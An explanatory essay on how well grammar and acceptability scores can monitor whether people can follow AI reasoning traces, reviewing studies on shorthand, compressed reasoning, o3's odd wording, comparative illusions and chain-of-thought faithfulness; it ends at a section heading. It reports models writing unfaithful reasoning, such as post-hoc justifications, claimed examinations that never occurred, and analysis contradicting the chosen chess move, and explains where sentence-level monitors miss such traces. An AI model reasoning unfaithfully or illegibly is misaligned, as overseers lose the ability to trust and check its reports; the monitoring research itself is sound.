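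ROSCOE's language scores failed this test. Nandi and colleagues report a combined result for perplexity and acceptability, with D between −0.022 and 0.023 for all five models. They also compared the combined score with existing human judgements of reasoning on four datasets. The highest D was 0.097, on ProofWriter, and D on GSM8K was again slightly negative, at −0.054.

These results are discouraging, but they don't show how Grammar would do on its own. It could be useful even if the combined score isn't, especially since repetitive text can score well on perplexity. The damage was also meant to make the reasoning worse, and much of it may have left the sentences grammatical. Other methods had trouble with it too, including a 2024 method that uses a language model as the judge and had a D of only about 0.03 to 0.04.

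MarODE, the score that Nandi and colleagues proposed, did best, with a D between 0.24 and 0.29. Most of its success came from a part that measures how the steps connect. This part simulates jumps from step to step, with jumps between similar steps more likely, and measures how often a jump lands on a neighbouring step, which should happen often if the steps are in a sensible order. By itself, this part had a D between 0.17 and 0.29. The comparison may favour MarODE somewhat, because the same researchers designed both the score and the damage. Still, it makes sense that a score that accounts for order would do better than one that rates sentences separately.

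Researchers still average acceptability scores over sentences for other purposes. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used nearly the same method as ROSCOE's Grammar score to track how a language model learned to write acceptable English. It applied a newer classifier, also trained on CoLA, to text that the model generated at different stages of its training. This text was ordinary prose, not reasoning traces.

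### What evaluators measure now

Grammar has largely dropped out of the evaluation of reasoning. In a survey of the field, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria that researchers use into four groups:

| Criterion | Question about a step |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does it agree with the facts given in the question or its sources? |
| Validity | Is it free of logical and arithmetical errors? |
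| Coherence | Have earlier steps supplied what it needs? |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the right answer? |

None of these is about grammar or fluency. "Coherence" is easy to misread here because ROSCOE's "language coherence" group consists of perplexity and Grammar. For Lee and Hockenmaier, a step such as "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier explains where 42 came from, even though the sentence is good English.

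Many evaluators now use a process reward model, which is a language model with a small added layer that gives each step a numerical score. Developers train it on steps that people have marked as right or wrong, or on estimates of how often a step leads to the correct answer. Other evaluators ask a general-purpose model to find the first mistake. Both approaches can take into account the question and the earlier steps, which ROSCOE's Grammar score doesn't use.

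The absence of grammar from the survey doesn't mean researchers tested grammar scores and rejected them. Most of this work evaluates whether reasoning is correct, to choose the best of several answers or to train better models. A supervisor may instead want to know whether people can still read a trace. A valid proof in a private notation would score well on validity but be useless to that supervisor.

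Work on legibility is closer to the supervisor's question. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades traces from 0 to 4 according to whether the user could follow the reasoning without outside help. Gibberish gets 0, and so does a trace in a different language from the user's prompt. Confused reasoning, wrong turns and grammatical errors lower the grade only if they make the trace hard to follow.

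*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests whether a trace helps a weaker model by showing that model progressively more of the trace and recording how often it reaches the right answer. Of the 12 reasoning models tested, GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems itself, but its traces ranked second to last in helping the weaker model. The paper also measured length, repetition and changes of strategy, but not grammar, so it can't show whether the less helpful traces were also less grammatical.

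Long traces remain difficult for many of the newer methods too. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing measures were not designed for traces in which a model hesitates, backtracks and corrects itself. A model may write a wrong step and then "Wait, this reasoning is not correct." A reader would probably find the correction helpful, but it may score poorly on validity or utility because it contradicts an earlier step and doesn't directly advance the solution.

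## False alarms on shorthand that a reader can follow

Shorthand is probably the most common cause of false alarms, because it breaks the rules of edited prose on almost every line and some reasoning models write a lot of it. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, often begins a long trace in fairly complete sentences, then increasingly drops verbs and the spaces after commas. DeepSeek gave the model slightly less reward for longer traces, which may have encouraged this.

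### What people leave out

People shorten headlines, diaries and notes in fairly regular ways, and linguists call these kinds of writing reduced registers. A headline writer turns "The minister is to resign over the report" into "Minister to resign over report" by dropping the articles and "is". Diary writers mostly drop subjects, especially "I", as in "Went to the bank. Felt ill." They usually do this at the start of a main clause and seldom inside a subordinate one, so "Felt ill because ate too much" sounds odd even in a diary. People taking lecture notes drop all of these words and also replace connectives with arrows and long words with abbreviations.

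Most of the missing words are easy to predict. When a diary entry begins with "Went", the obvious subject is the writer. Nouns, main verbs, numbers and "not" usually stay because a reader couldn't guess them. Shorthand is sometimes ambiguous, as in the headline "Police help dog bite victim", where an article and a hyphen would have shown that the police were helping a person.

Some spoken varieties also have rules for omitting words. African American English, which is a full variety of English and not a kind of shorthand, allows sentences such as "We better than before", without "are", and phrases such as "Rolanda bed", without the possessive ending. Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, wrote programs that apply such rules to standard English sentences, then had three speakers of the variety judge each of 2,556 results. By majority vote, the speakers accepted 96.6% of the changes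 that dropped an auxiliary or a form of "be", and 97.9% of those that dropped a possessive ending. All three agreed on 77.4% and 85.3%, respectively.

The speakers objected to the word "acceptability" because it reminded them of claims about "proper" English. Ziems and colleagues therefore asked, "Do the words and the order of the words make sense?" That would also be a good question for people judging traces, since it doesn't lead them to apply essay standards.

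### One proof step in two styles

This step proves that two consecutive whole numbers have no prime factor in common. In full prose, it might read:

"Suppose that a prime p divides both n and n + 1. Then p divides their difference, which is 1. This is impossible, so there is no such p."

In shorthand, it might read:

"Suppose prime p divides n, n+1. Then divides diff = 1. Impossible → no such p."

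| Shorthand | Full prose | How a reader fills the gap | What an error detector may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prime p" | "a prime p" | The argument works for any prime | Missing article |
| "Then divides" | "Then p divides" | Only p has divided anything so far | Missing subject |
| "diff = 1" | "their difference, which is 1" | "Diff" is a common abbreviation, and only two numbers are in play | Misspelling |
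| "Impossible" | "This is impossible" | It can only refer to the claim just made | Missing subject and verb |
| "→ no such p" | "so there is no such p" | The arrow stands for "so" | Punctuation, missing verb |

These predictions are based on how the detectors work, not on results from running them. The safest prediction is that detectors will flag missing articles, because learners of English often leave articles out and detectors are trained on many corrections of this mistake. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 15% of all corrections in the CoNLL-2014 student essays involved articles and similar words. A detector receives the same words whether a learner writes "Suppose prime p" by mistake or a mathematician writes it to save time.

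An acceptability classifier would probably give its lowest score to "Impossible → no such p". CoLA contains hardly any fragments like this, but it does contain unacceptable sentences with a word missing, such as "Maryann should leaving", so a classifier trained on it may mark the shorthand as unacceptable too.

### How the classifier scores human writing in other styles

Krishna and colleagues collected human writing in eleven styles and ran their CoLA-trained classifier on it. They also had their style-transfer system rewrite sentences from the other ten styles into each one. The table shows the share of sentences the classifier accepted for seven of the styles. The last column gives the results for the system's rewrites at its most predictable setting.

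| Style | Human sentences | Machine imitations |
|---|---|---|
| American prose, 1990–2010 | 96.8% | 87.7% |
| English tweets | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Transcribed telephone conversations | 63.1% | 77.0% |
| Shakespeare | 59.9% | 76.9% |
| African American English tweets | 56.4% | 71.6% |
| James Joyce | 48.2% | 79.8% |
| Romantic poetry | 40.2% | 58.9% |

The classifier rejected about 3% of the recent prose but 37% of the conversation. Krishna and colleagues warn that fluency scores on these styles can be misleading, and suggest that styles with varied words and syntax are too unlike CoLA for the classifier to score reliably.

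The classifier passed machine-written imitations of the five styles it passed least often at rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher than real examples. The imitations were probably closer to standard English. A separate program classified only 21% of the imitation African American English tweets as that dialect. If the same thing happens with traces, a model's trace that imitates textbook prose could score higher than a mathematician's real notes.

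Not every rejection in the table is a false alarm. Joyce wrote some sentences that few people can follow, and conversation includes false starts that listeners ignore but that may confuse readers. Nobody checked which of the rejected sentences were hard to understand. The conversation figure is the most relevant one here, because people talking on the telephone generally understand each other. None of the eleven styles is working notes, so the rate for mathematical shorthand is unknown. It could easily be higher, since notes also contain symbols.

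### How detectors handle informal and technical text

Flachs and colleagues tested two correction systems trained mostly on artificial errors and learners' writing. The table shows results for the better one.

| Text | Sentences with an error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2014 student essays | 76% | 45% | 29% |
| Informal posts from Yahoo Answers | 51% | 38% | 32% |
| Text from randomly chosen websites | 25% | 20% | 20% |
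| Journal articles, mostly physics and mathematics | 36% | 14% | 13% |

On the journal articles, about six of every seven changes matched nothing the editor had done. This is partly because text with fewer errors gives a system more chances to change something correct. But precision was lower on the journal articles than on the websites, even though the articles had more faulty sentences. The articles come from the 2016 competition, and its editors' inconsistency probably explains some of the difference.

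The Yahoo result overstates how well a system handles shorthand that a reader can follow. The posts contain slang and unconventional punctuation, which annotators corrected, and punctuation made up about 30% of all corrections. A system that adds a missing comma to a clear post therefore gets credit for finding an error. A supervisor who only wants to know whether people can follow the post would count that as a false alarm.

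Large language models also favor standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them preferred standard continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. Differences in sentence structure triggered this preference more strongly than other features of the variety. The preference could affect scores such as SLOR, which depend on the probability a model assigns to each sentence. A model asked to rewrite a trace may also correct more than it was asked to.

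### Reasoning that is short on purpose

Some researchers make models write shorthand because every token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and money to generate. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to use at most five words per reasoning step and gave them a few handwritten examples. One example asks how many lollipops Jason gave away if he had 20 and has 12 left. The whole draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8", which is easy to follow for a reader who has seen the question.

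Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, started from full traces instead. A small model ranked the tokens by importance, a program deleted the lowest-ranked ones, and the researchers trained a language model on what remained. Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, had a large model rewrite 10,000 modern Chinese traces in Classical Chinese, a terse literary language, then trained a smaller model on the rewritten versions. Rewriting cut the average trace from 1,458 characters to 421.

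| Method and test | Model | Usual reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Draft, GSM8K | GPT-4o | 95.4%, 205 tokens | 91.1%, 44 tokens |
| Chain of Draft, sports questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2%, 189 tokens | 97.3%, 14 tokens |
| TokenSkip, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2%, 213 tokens | 78.2%, 113 tokens |
| TokenSkip, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6%, 503 tokens | 46.7%, 349 tokens |
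| Classical Chinese, limit of 1,024 tokens | Qwen3 4B | 11.4%, 1,008 tokens | 52.9%, 394 tokens |
| Classical Chinese, limit of 6,144 tokens | Qwen3 4B | 58.8%, 3,390 tokens | 55.6%, 468 tokens |

Short reasoning often lowers accuracy by a few points, and sometimes by many more. Without the handwritten examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% on GSM8K with short drafts and 90.4% with ordinary reasoning. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because training data contains little text in this style. Larger models seem to lose less accuracy with TokenSkip. On GSM8K, it cut Qwen2.5-14B's reasoning from 313 tokens to 181 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.4%.

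Classical Chinese gains so much at 1,024 tokens mostly because the model finishes in time, whereas the original model ran out of space and gave no answer to 87.5% of the questions. Li and Zhou also trained a model on compact modern Chinese, which gave most of the same benefit. With the 6,144-token limit, that model scored 53.4% using only 274 tokens, so Classical Chinese was slightly more accurate but not shorter.

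All three studies measured answers and length, and none tested whether people could follow the shorthand. Xu and colleagues say their drafts stay transparent, which is plausible for the lollipop example. Li and Zhou had another language model grade 40 of the rewritten training traces, and it gave them an average of 4.33 out of 5 for readability. It passed 27, found minor problems in 11 and found major ones in 2, where exploratory reasoning had become a much more direct argument. The grader had the original trace next to each rewrite, which a supervisor wouldn't have, and it didn't grade what the trained model later wrote. Li and Zhou say that the check is no substitute for human evaluation and that compact reasoning can be harder to audit.

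A trace can also contain everything needed for the right answer but leave out what a reader needs. Xia and colleagues report that connectives such as "so" and "since" tend to rank low in importance. But these words often help a person checking an argument see which statement supports which. In one of their examples, a model works out that Marcus is 21, that he is half Leo's age, and that Leo is therefore 42. Compression turns the middle of this into "26 - 5 21 Marcus half Leo's age twice Marcus". The equals sign is gone, and "Leo's age" both ends one statement and begins the next. A reader who knows the problem can work it out, but people don't write notes this way. They drop words in predictable places, as in headlines and diaries, while a program that ranks tokens can drop them anywhere.

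One of Li and Zhou's alternative instructions explicitly told the rewriting model to favour steps that determine the answer over steps that explain it to people. The model trained on those rewrites was less accurate, scoring 51.0% with the 6,144-token limit against 55.6% for the main version.

### Where shorthand stops being followable

Readers can't follow shorthand when they can't recover what it leaves out from the text or from shared knowledge. Private abbreviations are the simplest case. If a trace uses "RQ" without defining it, readers have to guess its meaning from how it is used, and two readers may guess differently. "Diff" is fine because readers already know it, and so is a page of T's after "let T = total cost."

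Ordinary symbols can cause the same trouble. An arrow may mean "implies", "becomes", "approaches" or "next". In "n² even → n even", it clearly means "implies". In "x → 3, f → 9, done", the writer may have substituted 3 for x or taken a limit, and the difference could decide whether the proof works.

Dropping a negation is worse because the result still looks complete. "f not continuous at 0" is good shorthand, but without "not" it becomes equally good shorthand for the opposite claim, and would get much the same grammar score. Dropping words such as "all" and "some" causes the same problem. "Roots positive" could mean that every root is positive or that the equation has some positive roots. The order of "for every x" and "some y" also matters, since every person has a mother, but no one person is everybody's mother. Notes that say only "x, y exists" don't show which order was meant.

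The grammar score is therefore a poor guide to when shorthand becomes dangerous. It may fall a lot because of ten missing articles that do no harm, yet stay the same when a missing "not" invalidates the argument.

### Is o3's odd wording shorthand?

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its traces. Some researchers and commentators think that clipped traces mostly imitate the way people write notes, and that o3's strangest passages are a quirk of how OpenAI trained it. Others think that wording drifts away from ordinary English when training rewards only the outcome, unless developers prevent it.

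The best evidence for imitation comes from DeepSeek V3.2. On puzzles about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits each abbreviation into two tokens but keeps each full word as one, which suggests that the model was copying human habits rather than inventing a code to save tokens. The model also occasionally makes mistakes in Chinese that look like a hurried typist's, such as writing a character that sounds the same as the right one.

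This evidence is about another model, though, and it fits o3 badly. Writing "disclaim" twice doesn't shorten the text, and people don't do it in their notes. The Decoder's account of o3-style vocabulary showed that some of the words o3 uses often also changed meaning from place to place. Those who favour drift as the explanation point out that the odd words are common even when the model answers science questions, not just in a few strange tests. Traces from before o3's safety training have much less of the repetition but still use words in unusual senses, which suggests that the repetition and the shifts in meaning have different causes.

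Traces from other companies' models generally look more like English than o3's, but neither side can easily use this as evidence. It could mean that better training can prevent drift, or that the developers trained on readable traces or otherwise put pressure on the wording. Developers seldom publish enough detail to tell which.

The two explanations probably apply to different text. Imitated shorthand explains missing verbs and "Dg" well, while drift better explains "illusions". The origin matters less to a supervisor than whether a reader can recover the meaning. Flagging "Dg before Ct" in a puzzle that has already listed the animals would be a false alarm, but flagging "disclaim disclaim" would probably be right. A passage can be shorthand and still be impossible to follow, as when people can't understand their own old notes.

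### Expanding the shorthand before scoring it

A team could ask a language model to turn the shorthand into full sentences and then score those. This should remove most of the false alarms caused by missing articles and verbs, but the model may add reasoning that the trace didn't contain.

Xia and colleagues tried such an expansion with Llama 3.1 8B and took the result as evidence that compressed traces remain interpretable. Given the compressed trace for the problem about Marcus and Leo, the model wrote a clear solution, but it added the equations M = D − 5, M = L/2 and L = 2M, which appear in neither that trace nor the original. These equations are correct and make the argument easier to follow. They also show that the model was partly writing its own solution. A model that can solve most problems of this kind might produce an equally clear solution from a trace with a missing step, or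 from word salad containing the right numbers.

A high score after expansion is therefore weak evidence, because it mainly measures how well the expanding model writes. A few precautions would help:

- Keep the question and the final answer from the expanding model, so that it has less to build its own solution from.
- Have a program list every number, symbol and equation in the expansion that isn't in the trace. This would have caught M = D − 5.
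- Change a number in some traces on purpose. If the trace now says that Marcus is 23 and the expansion says 21, the model has corrected the trace instead of reading it.
- Expand each passage with two different models. If they disagree about what it claims, a human reader should look at it.

The first precaution has a drawback, because good notes often depend on the question. "20 - x = 12" means little to someone who hasn't read the question about Jason's lollipops. A team could supply the question without the answer and rely more on the altered numbers.

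Telling the model to change as little as possible is sensible, but may not be enough. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state while it runs, shifted the models' preference for standard English more than prompting did.

### Training a scorer on notes

Another remedy is to train the detector or classifier on the kind of writing it will judge. Flachs and colleagues did this for websites by training their better system further on 4,729 sentences. Its precision on website text doubled from 20% to 40%, but its recall fell from 20% to 15%. A scorer trained on notes would probably also raise fewer false alarms but miss more garbled lines.

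It would also need suitable examples, and no large public collection seems to label mathematical notes by whether people can follow them. An easier way to get some is to copy Ziems and colleagues, who used rules to convert existing test sentences, including some from CoLA, into African American English. A team could write rules that drop articles, subjects and forms of "be", apply them to acceptable sentences, and have people who write such notes check the results.

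The rules would have to be precise. A rule that deletes every form of "be" would turn "Maryann should be leaving" into "Maryann should leaving", which CoLA labels unacceptable, so the classifier would learn from contradictory labels. Headlines and notes drop "is" and "are" but rarely drop "be" after "should", so a rule limited to "is" and "are" would avoid this contradiction. The training set would also need plenty of word salad with its small words removed. Otherwise the classifier might learn to accept any text without articles and verbs.

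### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to keep the scorer and change the baseline. If a classifier passes 60% of a trace's sentences, that is far below the 97% it passes in recent prose but close to the 63% it passes in conversation. A suitable baseline for a mathematical trace is people's rough working or the model's own earlier traces. The comparison should also match the position in the trace. DeepSeek V3.2 gets terser as it goes on, so the end of one of its traces will look bad compared with the beginning of another.

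A baseline corrects the expected score but doesn't make the scorer better at distinguishing good shorthand from bad. Suppose 5% of a trace's sentences turn into word salad and the classifier rejects 90% of those. If the good sentences resemble recent prose, the share of all sentences it rejects would rise from 3.2% to 7.5%, which is easy to notice. If they resemble conversation, the share would rise from 36.9% to 39.6%, and most of the rejected sentences would still be harmless. A team could detect a change that small by averaging over many traces, but it would be little help in choosing which traces to read.

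The remedies work best in combination. A baseline from the same register takes little work and can show whether a model's writing has changed. Expansion takes a lot of work and is easy to misread, so it makes more sense for the lowest-scoring passages, with a person checking what the expanding model added. Training a new scorer is worthwhile only if a team has enough examples of both readable and unreadable notes to test whether the scorer that raises fewer false alarms also misses more unreadable notes.

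## Misses on well-formed text with no argument to follow

A program that scores one sentence at a time can pass a trace that nobody can follow, because it has no information about how the sentences fit together, however good its training examples are. Training the scorer on notes or changing the baseline can reduce false alarms on shorthand, but neither helps much with these misses.

### Why the order of the steps makes no difference

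Suppose a trace has segments s₁ to sₙ, and the scorer gives each segment sᵢ a score f(sᵢ) without using the others. The mean is

score = (f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₙ)) ÷ n

Reordering the segments only reorders the terms of the sum, so the score stays the same. Changing a premise changes only that premise's term, so a conclusion gets the same score whatever comes before it.

The minimum, the share of segments below a cut-off and the number of errors per 100 words don't depend on segment order either. The lowest running average can change, but only because reordering moves low-scoring segments closer together or further apart. If every segment scores 0.9, the running average is 0.9 in any order. As expected, ROSCOE's results for shuffled steps are near zero.

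When a scorer uses context, reordering the segments can change every segment's score, so the total may change too. For example, a language model can give each segment a log probability based on all the earlier ones. These add up to the log probability of the whole text, which usually differs from one order to another. But this measures how predictable the text is, and a familiar phrase can be predictable without following from anything. A scorer that uses only the previous segment as context also does not compare a step with a definition 40 lines earlier. Training a classifier on CoLA's isolated sentences gives it no examples of good or bad links between sentences.

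### Four versions of a short proof

This proof shows that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The scores in brackets are invented.

1. Let a and b be odd numbers. (0.97)
2. Then a = 2j + 1 and b = 2k + 1 for some whole numbers j and k. (0.85)
3. Adding these equations gives a + b = 2(j + k + 1). (0.80)
4. So a + b is even. (0.94)

One way to spoil the argument is to put its lines in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. Another is to replace line 3 with a platitude such as "This form reveals the underlying structure of the two numbers", which might score 0.96. A third is to make the argument circular by replacing lines 2 and 3 with "Their sum is even, so a + b = 2m for some whole number m" (0.88) and "Any number of the form 2m is even" (0.93).

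| Version | Mean score | Can a reader follow it? | Does it prove the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| Reordered | 0.89 | Only after rearranging it | Only after rearranging it |
| With the platitude | 0.93 | Not at line 3 | No |
| Circular | 0.93 | Yes | No |

The two versions that prove nothing score higher than the original, mainly because they contain less algebra.

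Most readers could repair the reordered version because it has only four lines. A 20-step proof has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, all with the same mean score, and few people would try to find the right one. Readers who know the proof could also supply the step that the platitude replaced, but that gets harder when the step is the difficult one.

The circular version is different because a reader can follow every line and see that line 2 assumes the conclusion. The argument is bad but readable, so a passing readability score is correct. Circularity is harder to notice in a long trace, where step 12 might rely on a claim that step 90 derives from step 12.

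### Sentences that seem fine but have no coherent meaning

Linguists call the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" a comparative illusion. *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion* (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with "More people have been to Russia than elephants have", which compares the number of people who have been there with the number of elephants that have. Read the same way, the illusion would compare the number of people with "the number of me".

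Wellwood and colleagues asked 64 people to rate such sentences from 1 to 7. The illusions averaged 3.33, against 5.82 for sound comparisons. But people disagreed a lot. For the sentences most like the Russia example, they chose "completely acceptable" almost as often as "completely unacceptable". None of these sentences used "I" or "we". A second experiment with 24 students included both pronouns, and the illusions averaged 4.62, against 5.86 for controls.

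The illusion was stronger when the event could happen to one person many times. In the first experiment, illusion sentences about repeatable events, such as eating pizza, averaged 3.62, while those about one-off events, such as graduating from high school, averaged 3.03. Wellwood and colleagues think that people first compare numbers of events, such as visits to Russia, and don't notice that the end of the sentence rules this reading out.

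Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, found a stronger effect, with 494 participants rating the illusions as highly as the acceptable controls. The choice of controls may explain part of the difference. For sentences ending in "than I have", the control was the clumsy "Many students have been to Russia more than I have", while Wellwood and colleagues used more natural comparisons.

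When people in an earlier study had to state the meaning, they mostly gave one of three answers: people have been to Russia more often than I have, I am not the only person who has been, or people have been but I haven't. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a reasonable guess about what the writer meant. A reader favours a meaning if people are likely to express it and if a slip could easily have turned it into the sentence on the page:

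P(meaning | sentence) ∝ P(meaning) × P(sentence | meaning)

This usually helps in conversation, but it could mislead someone reading a trace. Suppose a model debugging software writes "More tests have triggered the bug than the login test has." Two readers may both find the sentence acceptable, even though one concludes that the login test triggered the bug along with others and the other concludes that it never did. *Language Processing at Its Trickiest* (2020) notes that people who rate an illusion highly are often perplexed when asked what it means, and suggests that some never settle on a definite reading.

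A classifier that matched human ratings perfectly would therefore still pass some meaningless sentences. It is unclear whether existing classifiers pass them. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested four language models on 32 sets of sentences. BERT and RoBERTa gave the illusions better perplexity scores than unacceptable controls, as people would, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not. None of these models had been trained on CoLA, and such training could change the result.

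Reasoning models may be more sensitive to the problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 wrote much longer traces in response to comparative illusions than to similar sentences that make sense. The longer traces don't show that R1 identified what was wrong, though.

Comparative illusions are probably rare in traces. They matter mainly because they show that even people can rate a sentence "acceptable" when it makes no definite claim.

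### Unfollowable, invalid and unused reasoning

A well-written trace can have three quite different faults:

| Fault | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfollowable: readers can't tell what a step claims or how it supports the next | "This form reveals the underlying structure of the two numbers." | Ask readers to explain the step |
| Invalid: readers understand the step, but it doesn't follow | "All primes above 2 are odd, so all odd numbers above 2 are prime." | Check the inference |
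| Not what drove the answer: the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning | A correct derivation written after the model had settled on its answer | Change or remove steps and see whether the answer changes |

Only unfollowable reasoning is a readability failure, because a reader may understand an invalid or unused step perfectly well.

Researchers divide these faults in different ways. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating validity and faithfulness separately, with faithfulness meaning that a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses "unfaithful" more broadly, to include both reasoning constructed to justify a predetermined answer and chains that look coherent but contain gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. A published rate of unfaithful reasoning could therefore cover any of the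 three faults, depending on the definition.

### Plausible arguments for contradictory answers

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" In each of the 4,834 pairs, the correct answer to one question was Yes and to the other No. Each model answered every question ten times.

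In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning correctly placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it answered No. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered No, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The correct answer to this second question is Yes. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

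Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points on similar questions, and its mistakes went in that direction. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget.

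Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs may still be ambiguous, which makes the lowest rates hard to interpret. They also can't fully rule out that a different word order led a model to recall different facts. But in some pairs the model used the same facts and changed the argument, which a difference in recall wouldn't explain.

Both of Gemini's answers would probably score well on grammar, and many human readers would probably accept them too. A reader can follow each argument by itself and would notice the problem only by comparing the two.

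The same study looked for invalid steps in correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult American mathematics competition. One problem was to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1 and tried a single set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote "After careful examination of the constraints", though the trace contains no such examination, and correctly concluded that there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards.

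Arcuschin and colleagues found these shortcuts by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer eight yes-or-no questions about each important step, then reviewing the flagged responses by hand. Models with extended reasoning took these shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be quite different.

### Steps that don't affect the answer

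In an early test of whether a model uses its reasoning, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the answer stopped changing halfway through the trace, the model had probably written the rest after reaching its conclusion.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in them. They measured how much each change affected the model's confidence in its original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. For example, if confidence moves from 0.920 to 0.918 with the earlier steps intact and from 0.301 to 0.297 with them changed, the score is (0.002 + 0.004) ÷ 2 = 0.003. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score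 is 0.005 or less.

On MATH, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative by this standard. Many were intermediate calculations. The changes kept the grammar intact, so a grammar scorer would give the original and altered steps similar scores, whether or not the model used them.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed whole sentences instead. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including judging whether a film review was positive and solving grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The table shows how often the answer changed when they removed one sentence or shuffled all of them.

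| Model | Reviews: one removed | Reviews: shuffled | GSM8K: one removed | GSM8K: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 22% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 19% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 91% | 87.5% | 84% |

Kimi-K2.5's answers on GSM8K almost never depended on any particular sentence of its reasoning, yet its accuracy was 94 percentage points higher with reasoning than without it. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" because writing out some reasoning helps, but the individual steps are interchangeable.

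They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their reasoning steps, and their best example is o4-mini. But o4-mini's results look suspicious. Given the review and just one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time. One possible explanation is that many responses were blank or unreadable and were counted as changed answers. Elsewhere in the study, fixing the program that extracted answers cut one Claude result from 73% to 3.5%.

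The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the high share of decorative steps that Zhao and colleagues found in recent reasoning models. Removing a sentence and changing a number are different tests, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both studies still found many steps that made little difference to the answer.

A decorative step may still help a reader. In both tests, the model has the question and can often work around a missing or altered step. A line that checks the answer might have no effect on the model but help a person confirm the solution.

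### Fluency and correctness in chess

Chess allows a more direct comparison of fluency and correctness because a chess program can check many of the claims in a trace. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on example traces that compare several moves and estimate the chance of winning after each. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding either good moves alone or both good moves and accurate claims. A trace counted as consistent if the model chose the move it had rated most likely to win.

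| Model | Training | Found the best move | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Examples only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for moves | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for moves and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for moves | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for moves and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% |

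After training on moves alone, the Llama model played much better but contradicted its analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. A reader could find these contradictions by comparing the numbers in the trace, but scoring each sentence separately would miss them because "The best move is Rxf4" is equally grammatical whichever move the analysis favours.

In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues trained models on moves alone, without the example traces, so the reasoning had no fixed format. Three language models then rated the traces from 1 to 5. The fluency rating covered grammar, sentence structure and transitions, and was "independent of chess correctness". The clarity rating covered how specific and precise the analysis was. For Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o gave an average fluency of 3.9 to traces from both the model trained on moves alone and the model trained on moves and claims, but rated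 the first model's traces 2.8 for clarity and the second's 4.4.

Claude Opus 4.6's fluency ratings did differ, averaging 2.3 and 3.1. This may be because Claude more strictly followed the instruction to lower the fluency rating for repetitive reasoning. A classifier that scores each sentence separately would be closer to GPT-4o here, since repeating a good sentence doesn't lower its score.

### What counts against a grammar score

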